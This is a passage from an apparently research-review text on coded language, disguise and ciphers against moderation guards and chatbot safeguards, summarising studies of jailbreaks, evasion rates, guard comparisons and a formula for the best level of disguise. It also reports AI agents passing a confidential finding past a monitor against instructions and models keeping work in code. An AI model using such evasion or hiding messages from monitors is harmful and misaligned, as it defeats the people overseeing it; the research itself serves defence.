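Developers commonly remove toxic text from training data so that their models don't reproduce it. De Kock and colleagues suggest that this makes models worse at understanding extremist slang, and they recommend separate models for generating text and for monitoring it. If they are right, a guard built from a general-purpose model would have the same weakness. However, they didn't compare models trained with and without the toxic text, and slang confined to a few forums would be rare in training data even without filtering.

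The researchers tested whether training on forum text helps. They continued training XLM-T, a much smaller model that classifies text rather than generating it, on about nine million posts from each forum. They then trained it to classify a separate set of mostly jihadist and far-right texts. On English texts, its score for judging the level of radicalisation rose from 56.4% to 60.0% after training on posts from both forums. The largest gain, 5.2 points, came when it was trained on Incels posts and also learned to predict a text's ideology.

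The gains were uneven. Training on Incels posts raised the model's score for judging how urgently a text needed intervention from 64.6% to 68.1%, while training on Stormfront posts lowered it slightly to 63.8%. In French, the radicalisation score fell whichever forum the model had trained on, and adding a second task prevented the drop only in some cases. The researchers never asked XLM-T to define a term, so it may have learned the tone and topics of extremist writing without learning what the code words mean.

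Context can make up for some missing knowledge. Of the 100 messages that Okatsu and colleagues chose, 73 contained a term whose relevant meaning was missing from Wiktionary. The larger model interpreted 58 messages correctly with context, so at least 31 of those contained such a term, though the terms may have appeared elsewhere in its training data. Both models handled altered characters fairly well. They did worse with local abbreviations and with code words that also made sense literally, including a reference to child sexual abuse material that one model interpreted as an innocent phrase.

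Drug slang poses both problems because many drug names are ordinary words and new ones keep appearing. *Which social media platforms facilitate monitoring the opioid crisis?* warns that researchers who ask a model to list slang terms will miss new ones that differ from its training data, and advises finding terms in the posts themselves.

Recognising a drug reference in a post is easier than listing terms from memory. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) compares four models with fixed word lists on ambiguous drug names, on posts not selected by keyword, and on emergent slang. It concludes that the models can tell a term's drug sense from its ordinary one. However, a fixed list is a weak baseline for new slang because it can't contain terms that arose after it was compiled.

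*Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested four leading general-purpose models on the speech of people born from 2010 onwards, which draws heavily on games and memes. The models showed significant comprehension failures when the slang masked harassment, so small guards aren't the only models that can miss what a teenager means.

### From a definition to a verdict

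Decoding tests usually give the model a term and tell it that the term is coded. A guard first has to find the term among messages that are mostly plain text. Wan and colleagues checked 5,391 restaurant reviews and found coded language in only 19, or 0.35%. If GPT-5.4 performed on 10,000 such messages as it did on the English posts with the taxonomy, it would catch about 27 of the 35 coded messages and wrongly flag nearly 1,000 of the others. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend using detection for early screening, with a person or another model judging the harm, and warn against using it to remove posts automatically.

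Even with a correct definition, the guard may have nothing to block. One of the Incels posts that Llama translated correctly is written almost entirely in slang and advises readers to improve their looks and health through exercise. A guard that interpreted the slang correctly might reasonably allow the post, but it would flag the post if it treated the slang itself as evidence of harm.

A guard can also reach the right verdict without decoding the term. In the study by Okatsu and colleagues, students who couldn't work out the key word sometimes recognised from the surrounding chat that people were discussing cybercrime or an illegal sale. They failed the decoding test on those messages but knew enough to send the conversation to a moderator.

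## Experiments that disguise the same message step by step

A decoding test shows whether a model can recover a hidden meaning, but not whether it would flag the message. Some researchers have measured both by disguising a plainly worded message a little more at each step and checking whether a model still flags it and can still recover the original wording. Because the message itself stays the same, a steady fall in flagging must come from the disguise.

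Most of these experiments use general-purpose models as classifiers instead of dedicated guards, so they provide only indirect evidence of how the guards that operators run handle disguised messages.

### Two curves and the evader's best choice

In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Jan Fillies, Ronald Robertson and Jeffrey Hancock use two curves to describe the writer's trade-off between evading moderation and staying understandable. Let *d* be the amount of disguise, such as the number of altered words. Understandability, *U*, is the share of the audience that still recovers the meaning. Detectability, *D*, is the probability that the moderation model flags the message. Both should fall along a logistic curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again:

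$$U(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha_U(d-\beta_U)}} \qquad D(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha_D(d-\beta_D)}}$$

Each α sets how steeply its curve falls, and each β is the threshold where the curve crosses 50%. People who share a lot of background have a higher β<sub>U</sub> than the general public, so they can disguise messages more heavily among themselves.

A message has the best chance of getting past the guard and still being understood at the *d* that maximises *U*(1 − *D*). In an invented example, half the readers lose the meaning at four altered words, the guard's chance of flagging the message drops to half at two, and both α values are 2.

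| Altered words | Readers who understand (*U*) | Chance of a flag (*D*) | *U*(1 − *D*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 50.0% | 49.1% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 77.6% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 1.8% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 0.2% | 11.9% |

The writer does best with three altered words. When the curves are equally steep, the best number is always midway between the two thresholds, and the writer's gain depends on the distance between those thresholds. If the readers lost the meaning at two altered words and the guard stopped flagging at four, the writer's best result would be 1.4%.

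The formula is less reliable when the guard and the readers are equally good. With both thresholds at four words, it estimates that 25% of messages will get past the guard and still make sense to readers. It gets this figure by multiplying two averages, which assumes that the guard's failures are unrelated to the readers'. But if the guard failed on exactly the messages that readers couldn't understand, no message would both get through and make sense. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they have results for each message.

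### Twenty sentences in seven disguises

To test these ideas, the three researchers wrote 20 sentences of 10 to 15 words, each stating a common falsehood about COVID-19. They checked that GPT-4o classified every sentence as misinformation and asked it to pick the six words that mattered most to its decision. One researcher then altered words by hand, starting with the most important, until about 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the sentence was disguised. Applying seven kinds of disguise at these five levels to each of the 20 sentences produced 700 items.

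Seven models did two tasks on these items. In the detection task, each model judged three times whether a sentence contained misinformation, and the majority answer counted. In the recovery task, each model had to reconstruct the altered words, and an answer counted only if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

The kind of disguise mattered more than the choice of model. Misspellings that produced non-words or imitated a word's sound barely affected detection. With five words altered, six of the seven models still flagged most of the sentences with non-words, and five still flagged most of those with sound-based spellings. Code words reduced detection the most. GPT-4o-mini failed to flag 80% of the sentences with four code words, and it recovered the original only 40% of the time when a sentence contained just one.

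Fillies, Robertson and Hancock report a statistically significant decline in detection for 42 of the 49 combinations of model and disguise, and in recovery for 33. The individual results in their tables add up to 45 and 34, a discrepancy too small to change the conclusion. The test shows only whether performance falls steadily, not by how much. Two models showed no significant decline in recovering code words, apparently because they failed at the first code word and their performance could not drop further.

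The table gives the fitted 50% thresholds, in altered words, for two kinds of disguise. "Over 5" means the model stayed above 50% at every level tested.

| Model | Code words: detection | Code words: recovery | Misspelled as another real word: detection | Misspelled as another real word: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.01 | 3.28 | over 5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.66 | over 5 |
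| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.67 | 1.17 | 2.99 | over 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.71 or 3.70 | 0.85 | 4.18 | 4.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.23 | 0.50 | 3.96 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.68 | 0.80 | 4.89 | 0.81 |
| Ministral 8B | 2.59 | 0.50 | over 5 | 0.83 |

### Flagging without understanding

The three models that recovered code words best were the first three to stop flagging most sentences as code words were added. Llama 3.1 8B recovered fewer code words than Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet it kept flagging most sentences up to 2.68 code words, compared with 1.71 for Claude. This suggests that poor comprehension isn't the whole problem. If it were, the models that recovered the fewest code words should have been the easiest to get past.

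There are several possible reasons. Even with three code words, most of a sentence is still in plain English, so a model may recognise a familiar falsehood from the rest. Llama may also flag anything odd that seems to be about COVID-19. Or Claude may take the altered sentence literally and reasonably decide that it makes no false claim about the disease.

Testing true statements about COVID-19 in the same disguise would have helped to separate these explanations, but the paper describes no such controls.

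The results for words misspelled as other real words look more like a comprehension gap, though one within each model rather than between models. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok could reconstruct most of these words at every level, yet they stopped flagging most sentences after three or four levels. This could be a failure of judgment, but the models may not have decoded the altered words while classifying the sentences, since only the recovery task directed them to those words.

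The recovery scores probably understate what the models understood, because a model that answered with a synonym would fail the 95% test. The step-by-step disguises also put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because they remove the words it had relied on. The researchers define *U* for an audience, but they measured it on the same models that did the flagging and included no human participants, so the experiment can't show how far a guard falls behind human readers.

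Some of the figures are also doubtful. GPT-4o-mini's detection threshold is 2.71 code words in the detailed results but 3.70 in the comparison of all seven models. The lower figure fits the rest of the paper better. It implies that four code words would get about 87% of sentences past the model, close to the reported 80%, while a threshold of 3.70 on an equally steep curve implies about 61%.

A more serious problem is that Ministral and Qwen have identical recovery thresholds, to four decimal places, for five of the seven disguises. The models come from different companies, one is four times the size of the other, and their detection thresholds differ, so a mistake in compiling the results seems more likely than coincidence. Among the smaller models, only Llama and GPT-4o-mini have recovery scores that are much use. The fitted curves also give a few impossible thresholds, such as −0.95 words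 for GPT-4o's recovery of non-words.

### Harmless sentences in the same disguise

In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used 2,294 pairs of Korean sentences, each containing a toxic and a neutral version of the same sentence. They disguised both the toxic and the neutral version in the same way, combining two, three or four kinds of change.

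A multilingual toxicity classifier trained only on plain sentences had an F1 of 95.1 on plain text and 53.7 on disguised text. Training it on disguised sentences instead raised its F1 to 89.6 on disguised text and 96.3 on plain text. The classifier was evidently large enough for the task but had lacked disguised examples in its training. However, the same rules generated the disguises for training and testing, so it may have learned those rules rather than how to recognize disguised text in general.

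The researchers also asked larger models to restore disguised neutral sentences to plain Korean. GPT-4.1 did this best, but here too the best model at recovering text had no clear lead in classification, as small classifiers trained on disguised text came close to it or beat it at labeling toxic sentences.

The effect of a disguise depends on the language. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) tested nine models on toxic Chinese text, and all of them detected less of it when it was disguised. OpenAI's o3-mini detected 91.8% of the undisguised text and an average of 70.1% across eight kinds of disguise. It detected only 48.6% when the disguise used sound-alike characters, whereas sound-based spellings had barely affected detection in English.

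A likely reason is that a sound-alike Chinese character usually has its own meaning, so it works more like an English word misspelled as another real word. Disguises sometimes differ less in their effect. In *Harder to Defend* (2026), four kinds of surface disguise got toxic Chinese text past large models at similar average rates, from 64% to 68%.

### Chinese characters that people can still read

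In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with harmful and harmless posts. Many Chinese characters are made of smaller parts, so the researchers disguised the posts by either writing the parts as separate characters or swapping some parts for similar-looking symbols from other scripts.

The researchers took 980 posts from three existing datasets and marked the words each post's label depended on. They then disguised only those words, only the rest of the post, or both. Twelve models labeled each post as hostile to a social group, abusive in some other way, benign, or too dependent on context to decide. The first two labels count as harmful. The researchers compared every disguised post with its original, using the same model, prompt and format.

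Across 176,916 such pairs, the disguise raised the miss rate by 6.1 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 4.7. When the models were right about the original post, they made the same decision about the disguised version 75.7% of the time.

| What the researchers disguised | Correct decisions that the models kept |
|---|---|
| Everything except the key words | 81.6% |
| The key words only | 77.3% |
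| Both | 68.3% |

When both parts were disguised, the miss rate rose by 12.5 points. The false alarm rate also rose, so the models had become worse at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. If they had only flagged odd text more often, false alarms would have risen but misses would have fallen.

Two annotators looked at 572 disguised characters, one at a time and without context, and correctly identified the original in 99.13% of their 1,144 answers. This is good evidence that the disguise leaves enough information to identify a character, but weaker evidence that people can read whole disguised posts. The researchers had picked disguises that looked recoverable, and they didn't ask the annotators to read sentences full of them.

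The 75.7% figure also makes the disguise look more damaging than it was. The published results by label imply that the models agreed with the reference labels on about 50% of the original posts and 45% of the disguised ones. The disguise turned a correct decision into a wrong one on about 12% of the pairs and a wrong decision into a correct one on about 7%. Changes in both directions suggest that many posts were borderline. The human annotators also often disagreed before they settled on final labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.33).

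Some of the original posts came from collections of posts that their writers had already disguised, so the benchmark measures the effect of adding more disguise.

### Which step went wrong

Wang and colleagues also asked each model to copy out the visible text and write down its intended message. They then checked reading, recovery of the message and judgment in turn, and recorded the first error. On the disguised posts, the first error was in reading for 24.8% of responses, in recovery for 12.0% and in judgment for 32.8%. The remaining 30.4% were right at every step.

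These shares depend on how closely the model's text must match the reference. Across looser and stricter criteria, reading errors ranged from 16.7% to 33.8%, recovery errors from 9.6% to 14.6%, and judgment errors from 26.5% to 38.9%.

Some of the reading errors may come from models that understood the post. The models were instructed to copy the disguised characters exactly, so a model that automatically restored the original characters could fail the reading check. Many of the judgment errors probably have nothing to do with the disguise, since the models disagreed with the reference labels on half of the original posts.

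Based on the published figures, the models seem to have labeled posts only slightly better when they recovered the text. Only 30.4% of responses were right at every step, but about 45% had the right final label, so about 15% must have reached it despite a reading or recovery error. The models therefore labeled about 40% of posts correctly after such an error, compared with 48% when they had read and recovered the text properly.

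The researchers also tried warning the models that the text might be deliberately disguised. On a balanced subset of 157 posts, the warning helped the models keep only 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points more of their correct decisions on average, depending on the disguise and on whether the model received text or an image.

The effects on some models were larger than the averages. When look-alike symbols covered the whole post, the warning raised GPT-5.5's share from 66.7% to 76.8% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 62.8% to 58.1%. Two Intern models gained an average of 8 points with look-alike symbols and 11 with split characters. A prompt that also included examples of disguised characters helped these two models less than the warning alone.

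Showing the models a picture of the text also had mixed results. They did better with look-alike symbols but worse with characters split into parts.

### Smaller and larger siblings

SinoGlyphBench includes smaller and larger models from the same developers. The table shows the share of correct decisions each model kept when the whole post was disguised, with text input and no warning.

| Smaller model | Larger model | Split characters: smaller | Split characters: larger | Look-alike symbols: smaller | Look-alike symbols: larger |
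|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 | 71.2% | 83.0% | 48.0% | 66.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.6% | 63.3% | 60.6% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.5% | 85.6% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.2% | 98.1% | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| Intern-S2 Preview | Intern-S1-Pro | 82.0% | 51.9% | 66.3% | 43.3% |

The larger model usually kept more, but often by only a few points. Each percentage is based on roughly 90 to 110 posts, so differences that small could be chance. Only the GPT and Intern pairs differ clearly. The larger GPT model kept more, but Intern-S2 Preview, with 35 billion parameters, did far better than Intern-S1-Pro, which has a trillion. Intern-S2 Preview belongs to a later generation, and differences in training may have outweighed size.

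DeepSeek and Intern publish their models' sizes. For the other three pairs, the order in the table is based on how the developers position their products. Even the smallest model here is far larger than the 0.6-billion-parameter guard that Oblakov and colleagues built, so these pairs can't show what happens at that scale.

### Models that reword posts until they pass

Determined users try again after a rejection, which a fixed set of disguises doesn't capture. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by having a language model reword harmful Chinese posts over 12 rounds while receiving the moderating model's verdicts. The original posts were 5,002 real ones that had got past platform moderation until users reported them. A rewording counted as a success only if it passed moderation and still conveyed the harmful meaning. This criterion resembles the *U*(1 − *D*) formula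 but scores evasion and meaning together for each post.

After 12 rounds, an average of 80.3% of the rewordings succeeded against seven large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Against small models (around 4 to 16 billion parameters), the average was 91.2%. Most of that difference comes from two of the five categories: abuse, and gambling and fraud.

| Category | Success against large models | Success against small models |
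|---|---|---|
| Abuse | 62.5% | 95.3% |
| Gambling and fraud | 89.8% | 99.7% |
| Spam | 78.0% | 82.9% |
| Advertising that diverts users elsewhere | 82.2% | 86.0% |
| Pornography | 91.7% | 93.4% |

The large models recognised reworded abuse much better than the small ones did, but were hardly any better at recognising pornography. The small models were also tested after extra safety training on real moderation data, which made little difference. The evasion rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model, and the other two became slightly easier to evade.

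These rates don't measure how often moderation misses ordinary users' posts. The score counts any posts that the moderating model would have passed without rewording, and the original posts had already got past a platform's moderation. One model both reworded the posts and judged whether their meaning had survived. It could compare each new version with the original, which is easier than judging the new version alone, as a reader would have to.

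People who checked a sample of the posts that passed agreed with 83.8% of the model's decisions that the harm was still recognisable. Jian and colleagues nevertheless consider their rates conservative, because the model underestimated the harm more often than it overestimated it. They didn't test harmless posts, so the models' false-alarm rates are unknown.

Other simulations have two models communicate while another model moderates them. *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) always used GPT-3.5 with a keyword filter as the moderator. GPT-4 learned to get messages past this moderator in fewer rounds than GPT-3.5 did. In a simulated forum where the moderator removed offending posts, four participants needed to get ten replies accepted. After practice, this took an average of 11.7 attempts with GPT-4 and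 26.7 with GPT-3.5.

A follow-up, *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested four models as writers, with GPT-4o-mini as the moderator. Each pair of writers had to exchange either a secret number or the details of an illegal pet sale. As the 50 rounds went on, the pairs generally conveyed more of the information correctly and talked for longer before the moderator stopped them. In the pet scenario, GPT-4o managed 136 turns in total, compared with 74 for GPT-4o-mini.

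Both studies show that a stronger writer is harder to moderate, but the researchers never changed the moderator, so the studies don't show whether a weaker one misses more. The follow-up also has no significance tests, and its scenarios are private conversations between two participants, with no wider audience to keep informed.

The writers in the follow-up mostly used analogies and indirect descriptions and rarely invented real code words. Forty human raters generally found the analogies and descriptions understandable but sometimes forced. The raters saw only successful conversations by GPT-4o, so their scores don't cover the failures. The researchers suspect that safety and style training pushes models towards conventional language. If so, the simulations underrepresent the slang and shared references that people use.

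In all three studies, the researchers told the models to evade moderation, so the results show what models can do on request, not how often they would do it unprompted. Models can also evade monitoring without being asked. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), several pairs of AI agents learned to pass on a confidential finding against their instructions while a monitor read every message.

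## Tests of guards and of the chatbots they protect

A chatbot has to understand a coded request before it can give a harmful answer, so this section starts with what coded language chatbots can understand.

### Why generators answer encoded requests

A generator first learns language from an enormous and varied body of text. Developers then use a much smaller set of examples to teach it which requests to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, argue that the first stage gives a model many abilities that the second doesn't cover, a problem they call mismatched generalization. For instance, a model may learn a cipher from the web but never be trained to refuse requests written in it.

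Researchers took 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to test their own models, and put both the requests and the replies into a standard computer encoding. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 34% of the requests and refused 66%. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a harmful answer to 3% and refused 6%. The remaining 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding, and this inability prevented harmful answers more often than GPT-4's safety training did.

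These results fit the theory, though not perfectly. GPT-4 refused two-thirds of the encoded requests, so its safety training must have carried over to some encoded text. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to three of the 32 requests, compared with one of the 32 in plain words. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to detect harmful content and refuse once it starts replying in plain words. The models are also now very old, and the researchers had no access to their training data, so they could confirm the explanation only indirectly. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same explanation to combined attacks, on the hypothesis that techniques that fail individually can succeed together.

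Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that can't decode a message can't recognise the threat in it. A weaker guard can either flag any message written in code, at the risk of blocking harmless ones, or check the generator's reply instead.

### What a cipher costs the generator

A model may answer badly if it spends its effort on decoding a cipher. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic measured this effect in the company's Claude models. They collected 28 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), 19 of which used ciphers. They then put harmless multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology, into each jailbreak and compared the scores with those for the same questions in plain words.

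Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% with no limit on its thinking. Based on the published scores, Sonnet 4 lost about 24%, Sonnet 4.5 about 19% and Opus 4.5 about 12%. Opus 4.6 lost about 11% without the extra thinking, which therefore accounts for part of its advantage.

These averages include the nine jailbreaks without ciphers, which only slightly reduced the performance of any model above Haiku. The performance loss from complex ciphers shrank more gradually as the models became more capable. To find out why, the researchers read transcripts from three of the models on one benchmark. Success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy on the task (*r* = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 decoded four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

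Averaged over all the models, the jailbreaks lowered scores by 21.8% on the benchmark that needs the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that mainly tests recall. A model can evidently decode a question and still answer it less well than it would the same question in plain words.

The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result. Opus 4.6, with extra thinking, most often did best when told to write out the decoded text before answering, while Haiku most often did best when it had to answer at once. A guard that outputs a single token can't write out the decoded text, even if it is built from the same model as the generator.

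The experiment used harmless questions, so it measures whether models can understand a coded request, not whether they would refuse a harmful one. It also covers only one developer's models.

### Seven smaller generators

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven open-weight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests. They used 50 prompts for each of five kinds of attack: direct requests, role-play, hypothetical scenarios, attempts to cancel the model's instructions, and prompts disguised with altered letters, ciphers or foreign languages.

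A language model judged the replies and rated 62.3% of those to disguised requests as fully or partly harmful, compared with 7.7% of those to direct requests. The rate for disguised requests ranged from 56% to 72% across the models tested. Most of these harmful replies were only partly harmful, as the judge rated just 7.1% of all replies to disguised requests as fully harmful.

The ratings are uncertain. The judge, Phi-4, is also one of the seven models under test, and it received only the first 500 characters of each reply. Niloy and Rahaman haven't yet validated it against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

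Attacks tended to succeed less often against larger models, but the correlation between size and overall success rate was not statistically significant (Spearman's ρ = −0.64, *p* = 0.12). This doesn't show that size is irrelevant, because with only seven models a correlation would have to be at least about 0.79 in magnitude to reach the usual threshold. The overall rate also combines all five kinds of attack. For disguised requests alone, the published rates give a correlation of only about −0.19.

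A weak correlation would make sense if larger models understood more of the codes but also refused more of what they understood. The judge labeled confused replies separately, which could help test this, but the published rates don't show how many of the disguised requests produced such replies.

### Guards before and after the generator

Most research on jailbreaks tests the generator alone. In practice, an attack has to get the request past one guard, get a harmful answer from the generator, and get that answer past a second check. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the whole sequence.

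They gathered 417 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. They then ran ten published attacks, which fall into five classes:

- attacks that use automated search to optimise the wording
- attacks in which another language model writes the prompt
- attacks that disguise the request by rewording it, splitting it up or placing it in a story
- attacks that turn it into a programming task
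- attacks that build up to it over several turns

One of the programming attacks encrypts the request, which makes it the closest to a cipher.

The six guards were just as varied. OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard are designed to detect harmful content. Prompt Guard, also from Meta, and InjecGuard are designed to detect attempts to manipulate a model. GradSafe examines how a prompt affects the internal gradients of a language model, and works only on requests. For the sixth guard, the researchers asked o3, a large OpenAI reasoning model, whether a text was harmful.

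The table shows what happened when the researchers sent encrypted requests to GPT-4o. The first two columns give each guard's results on unencrypted requests about the same topics.

| Guard | Plain harmful requests flagged | Plain harmless requests flagged | Encrypted requests flagged | GPT-4o's replies flagged | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 10% | 59% | 41% |
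| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 39% | 85% | 13% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 38% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 100% | 51% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 0% | – | 100% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 97% | 95% | 2% |

Xin and colleagues correctly conclude that at least one guard can detect nearly every attack they tried, but the detection rates may overstate how well the guards recognise harm. Prompt Guard flagged all the encrypted requests, but it also flagged every harmless request in plain words, so an operator who relied on it would have to reject ordinary users too. InjecGuard caught every encrypted request but only 47% of the plain harmful ones, which suggests that it recognised the form of the attack rather than the harm in it.

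Llama Guard's results come closest to demonstrating a comprehension gap. It flagged 96% of the harmful requests in plain words and 39% when they were encrypted, while GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 71% of the encrypted ones. Even with the least possible overlap between these results, Llama Guard flagged 28% of the requests in plain words but missed their encrypted versions, which GPT-4o understood well enough to answer harmfully.

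The second check closed much of this gap. Llama Guard flagged 85% of GPT-4o's replies, and only 13% of the exchanges got past it at both checks. Some of those may have been refusals or useless answers, so harm could have reached the user in fewer than 13% of exchanges. The flag rate of OpenAI's moderation service rose even more between the two checks, from 10% to 59%.

Checking replies also worked better with chatbots that gave harmful answers more often, presumably because they had decoded the request. Llama Guard flagged 43% of replies from Vicuna-7B, which answered 12% of the encrypted requests harmfully, and 77% of replies from GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 54% harmfully.

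Only o3 did well on both plain and encrypted requests without flagging everything. It may have decoded the encrypted requests, or it may have treated the encryption itself as suspicious. Xin and colleagues measured false alarms only on plain text, so their results don't show which. As a guard, o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per sample, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds.

A few of the published figures can't be right. For one attack on GPT-4o, Prompt Guard reportedly flagged 99% of requests, yet 29% of the exchanges passed both checks. For the encrypted attack, five guards each have identical results with two generators, Mistral and Qwen, even in the columns for replies. The rows for GPT-4o with encrypted requests are at least arithmetically possible.

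### When the reply is in code too

A guard that reads replies loses its advantage if the chatbot also answers in code. Zhu and colleagues tested this kind of attack on the classifier Anthropic has deployed to stop misuse of biology. The classifier judges the request and the reply together. They applied their jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology requests and counted how many exchanges the classifier failed to block.

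Most of the jailbreaks got almost nothing past the classifier. One complex cipher got 52–92% of exchanges through, depending on the generator, but it lowered the models' accuracy on harmless questions by about a third. An exchange counted as evasion if the classifier did not block it, even if the generator had misread the cipher and replied with nonsense.

The most successful attack put machine-optimised text in front of the question and left the question itself readable instead of encoding it. This got 92–100% of the exchanges past the classifier and lowered accuracy by less than 5%. A guard that could decode every cipher might therefore still fail on text it can read.

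A generator also has difficulty staying in code during a long task. When Zhu and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a coded instruction to carry out as an agent, it decoded the instruction once and did the rest of its work in plain text, where a monitor could read it. Even when they told it to stay in code and gave it examples, it did so in only 27.5–76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported worse results for guards that check a generator's output. The team, from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, tested 18 guards on English and Chinese requests, on four generators' reasoning before replying, and on their replies. Of the ten kinds of attack tested, encryption reduced the guards' performance most at every stage. On replies, YuFeng-XGuard-8B had an F1 of 35.2% under encryption, compared with 86.1% overall,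 and PolyGuard-8B had 29.9%, compared with 84.2%.

This seems to contradict the finding that replies are easier to check, but the small size of the generators may explain it. Two had 8 billion parameters and two came from Google's compact Gemma 4 line, so they may have failed to decode many of the requests or answered partly in code. If few of the replies to encrypted requests were harmful, F1 would fall even if the guards made errors at their usual rates, because there would be fewer correct flags relative to false alarms. The result is good evidence that encryption makes guards less accurate, but it doesn't measure how much harm they would miss.

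### Small and large guards on the same disguised requests

Comparing different sizes of the same guard helps show whether disguise hampers small guards more than large ones. Oblakov and colleagues did this as part of a test of 35 guards, but they ran the test to evaluate their own guard, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, so they have an interest in the outcome. They also wrote the Russian test set behind the figures below and used it while developing their guard. They ran each guard once, and nobody outside the team has reproduced the comparison.

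The set contains 345 harmful requests, each tested in plain words and in eight disguises. Most of the disguises are surface changes, but one is a keyboard-layout substitution, which works like a simple cipher, and another rewrites the request in informal language.

| Guard | Parameters (billions) | Misses: plain | Misses: disguised | False alarms: plain | False alarms: disguised | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
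| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 | 14% | 21% | 7% | 12% | 37 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 | 9% | 18% | 4% | 4% | 97 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% | 153 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 | 12% | 31% | 3% | 5% | 17 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% | 72 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 | 32% | 27% | 9% | 13% | 21 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% | 63 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% | 86 ms |
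| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% | 14 ms |

YuFeng-XGuard's results fit the idea of a comprehension gap. The small version missed only 2 percentage points more of the plain requests than the large one did, or about seven requests, but 10 points more of the disguised requests. Reducing the model's size seems to have hurt its ability to read disguised text much more than its knowledge of what counts as harmful.

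Qwen3Guard doesn't follow this pattern, because disguise made all three versions worse by similar amounts. The smallest version missed 6 points more than the largest on both plain and disguised requests. The gap between the 0.6-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions narrowed from 5 points on plain requests to 3 on disguised ones.

This came with more false alarms from the small Qwen3Guard, though. It flagged 4 points more harmless text than the largest version when the text was plain, and 7 points more when it was disguised. Disguise raised the sum of the two error rates by 12 points for the smallest Qwen3Guard and 9 for the largest, compared with 21 points for the small YuFeng-XGuard and 11 for the large one. Disguise therefore clearly widened the gap between small and large versions of YuFeng-XGuard, and perhaps slightly widened it for Qwen3Guard.

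Llama Guard 3 is an exception in the other direction. Its small version had a miss rate 11 percentage points lower than the large version's on both plain and disguised requests. But it also raised more false alarms, so it may be more likely to flag any request.

Size predicts performance even less well across different families of guards. OpenGuardrails, with 15 billion parameters, missed 40% of the disguised requests, while the version of PolyGuard with half a billion parameters missed 41%.

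*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested whether guards give the same score to different wordings of the same message. Three guards with 1 to 2 billion parameters were inconsistent in much the same way as larger ones. Paraphrases are usually easy to read, so the small guards' inconsistency probably wasn't due to being too small to decode the text.

In Wu and colleagues' test, YuFeng-XGuard's two sizes had nearly equal F1 scores on requests, 88.2% and 88.3%. On the reasoning that generators wrote, the larger version scored nearly 8 points higher. This again suggests that a small guard can match a larger one on easy material and fall behind on hard material, although the reasoning was not generally in coded language.

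A guard's rank can also depend heavily on the test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91% of prompts from public benchmarks but only 34% of newly written ones, which could mean that the public prompts resembled its training data. Oblakov and colleagues have not published their Russian set, so other developers could not have trained on it. Qwen3Guard-8B missed 8% of the plain harmful requests in that set, so it is unlikely to fail on unfamiliar text in general.

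### Why the plain and disguised scores don't compare

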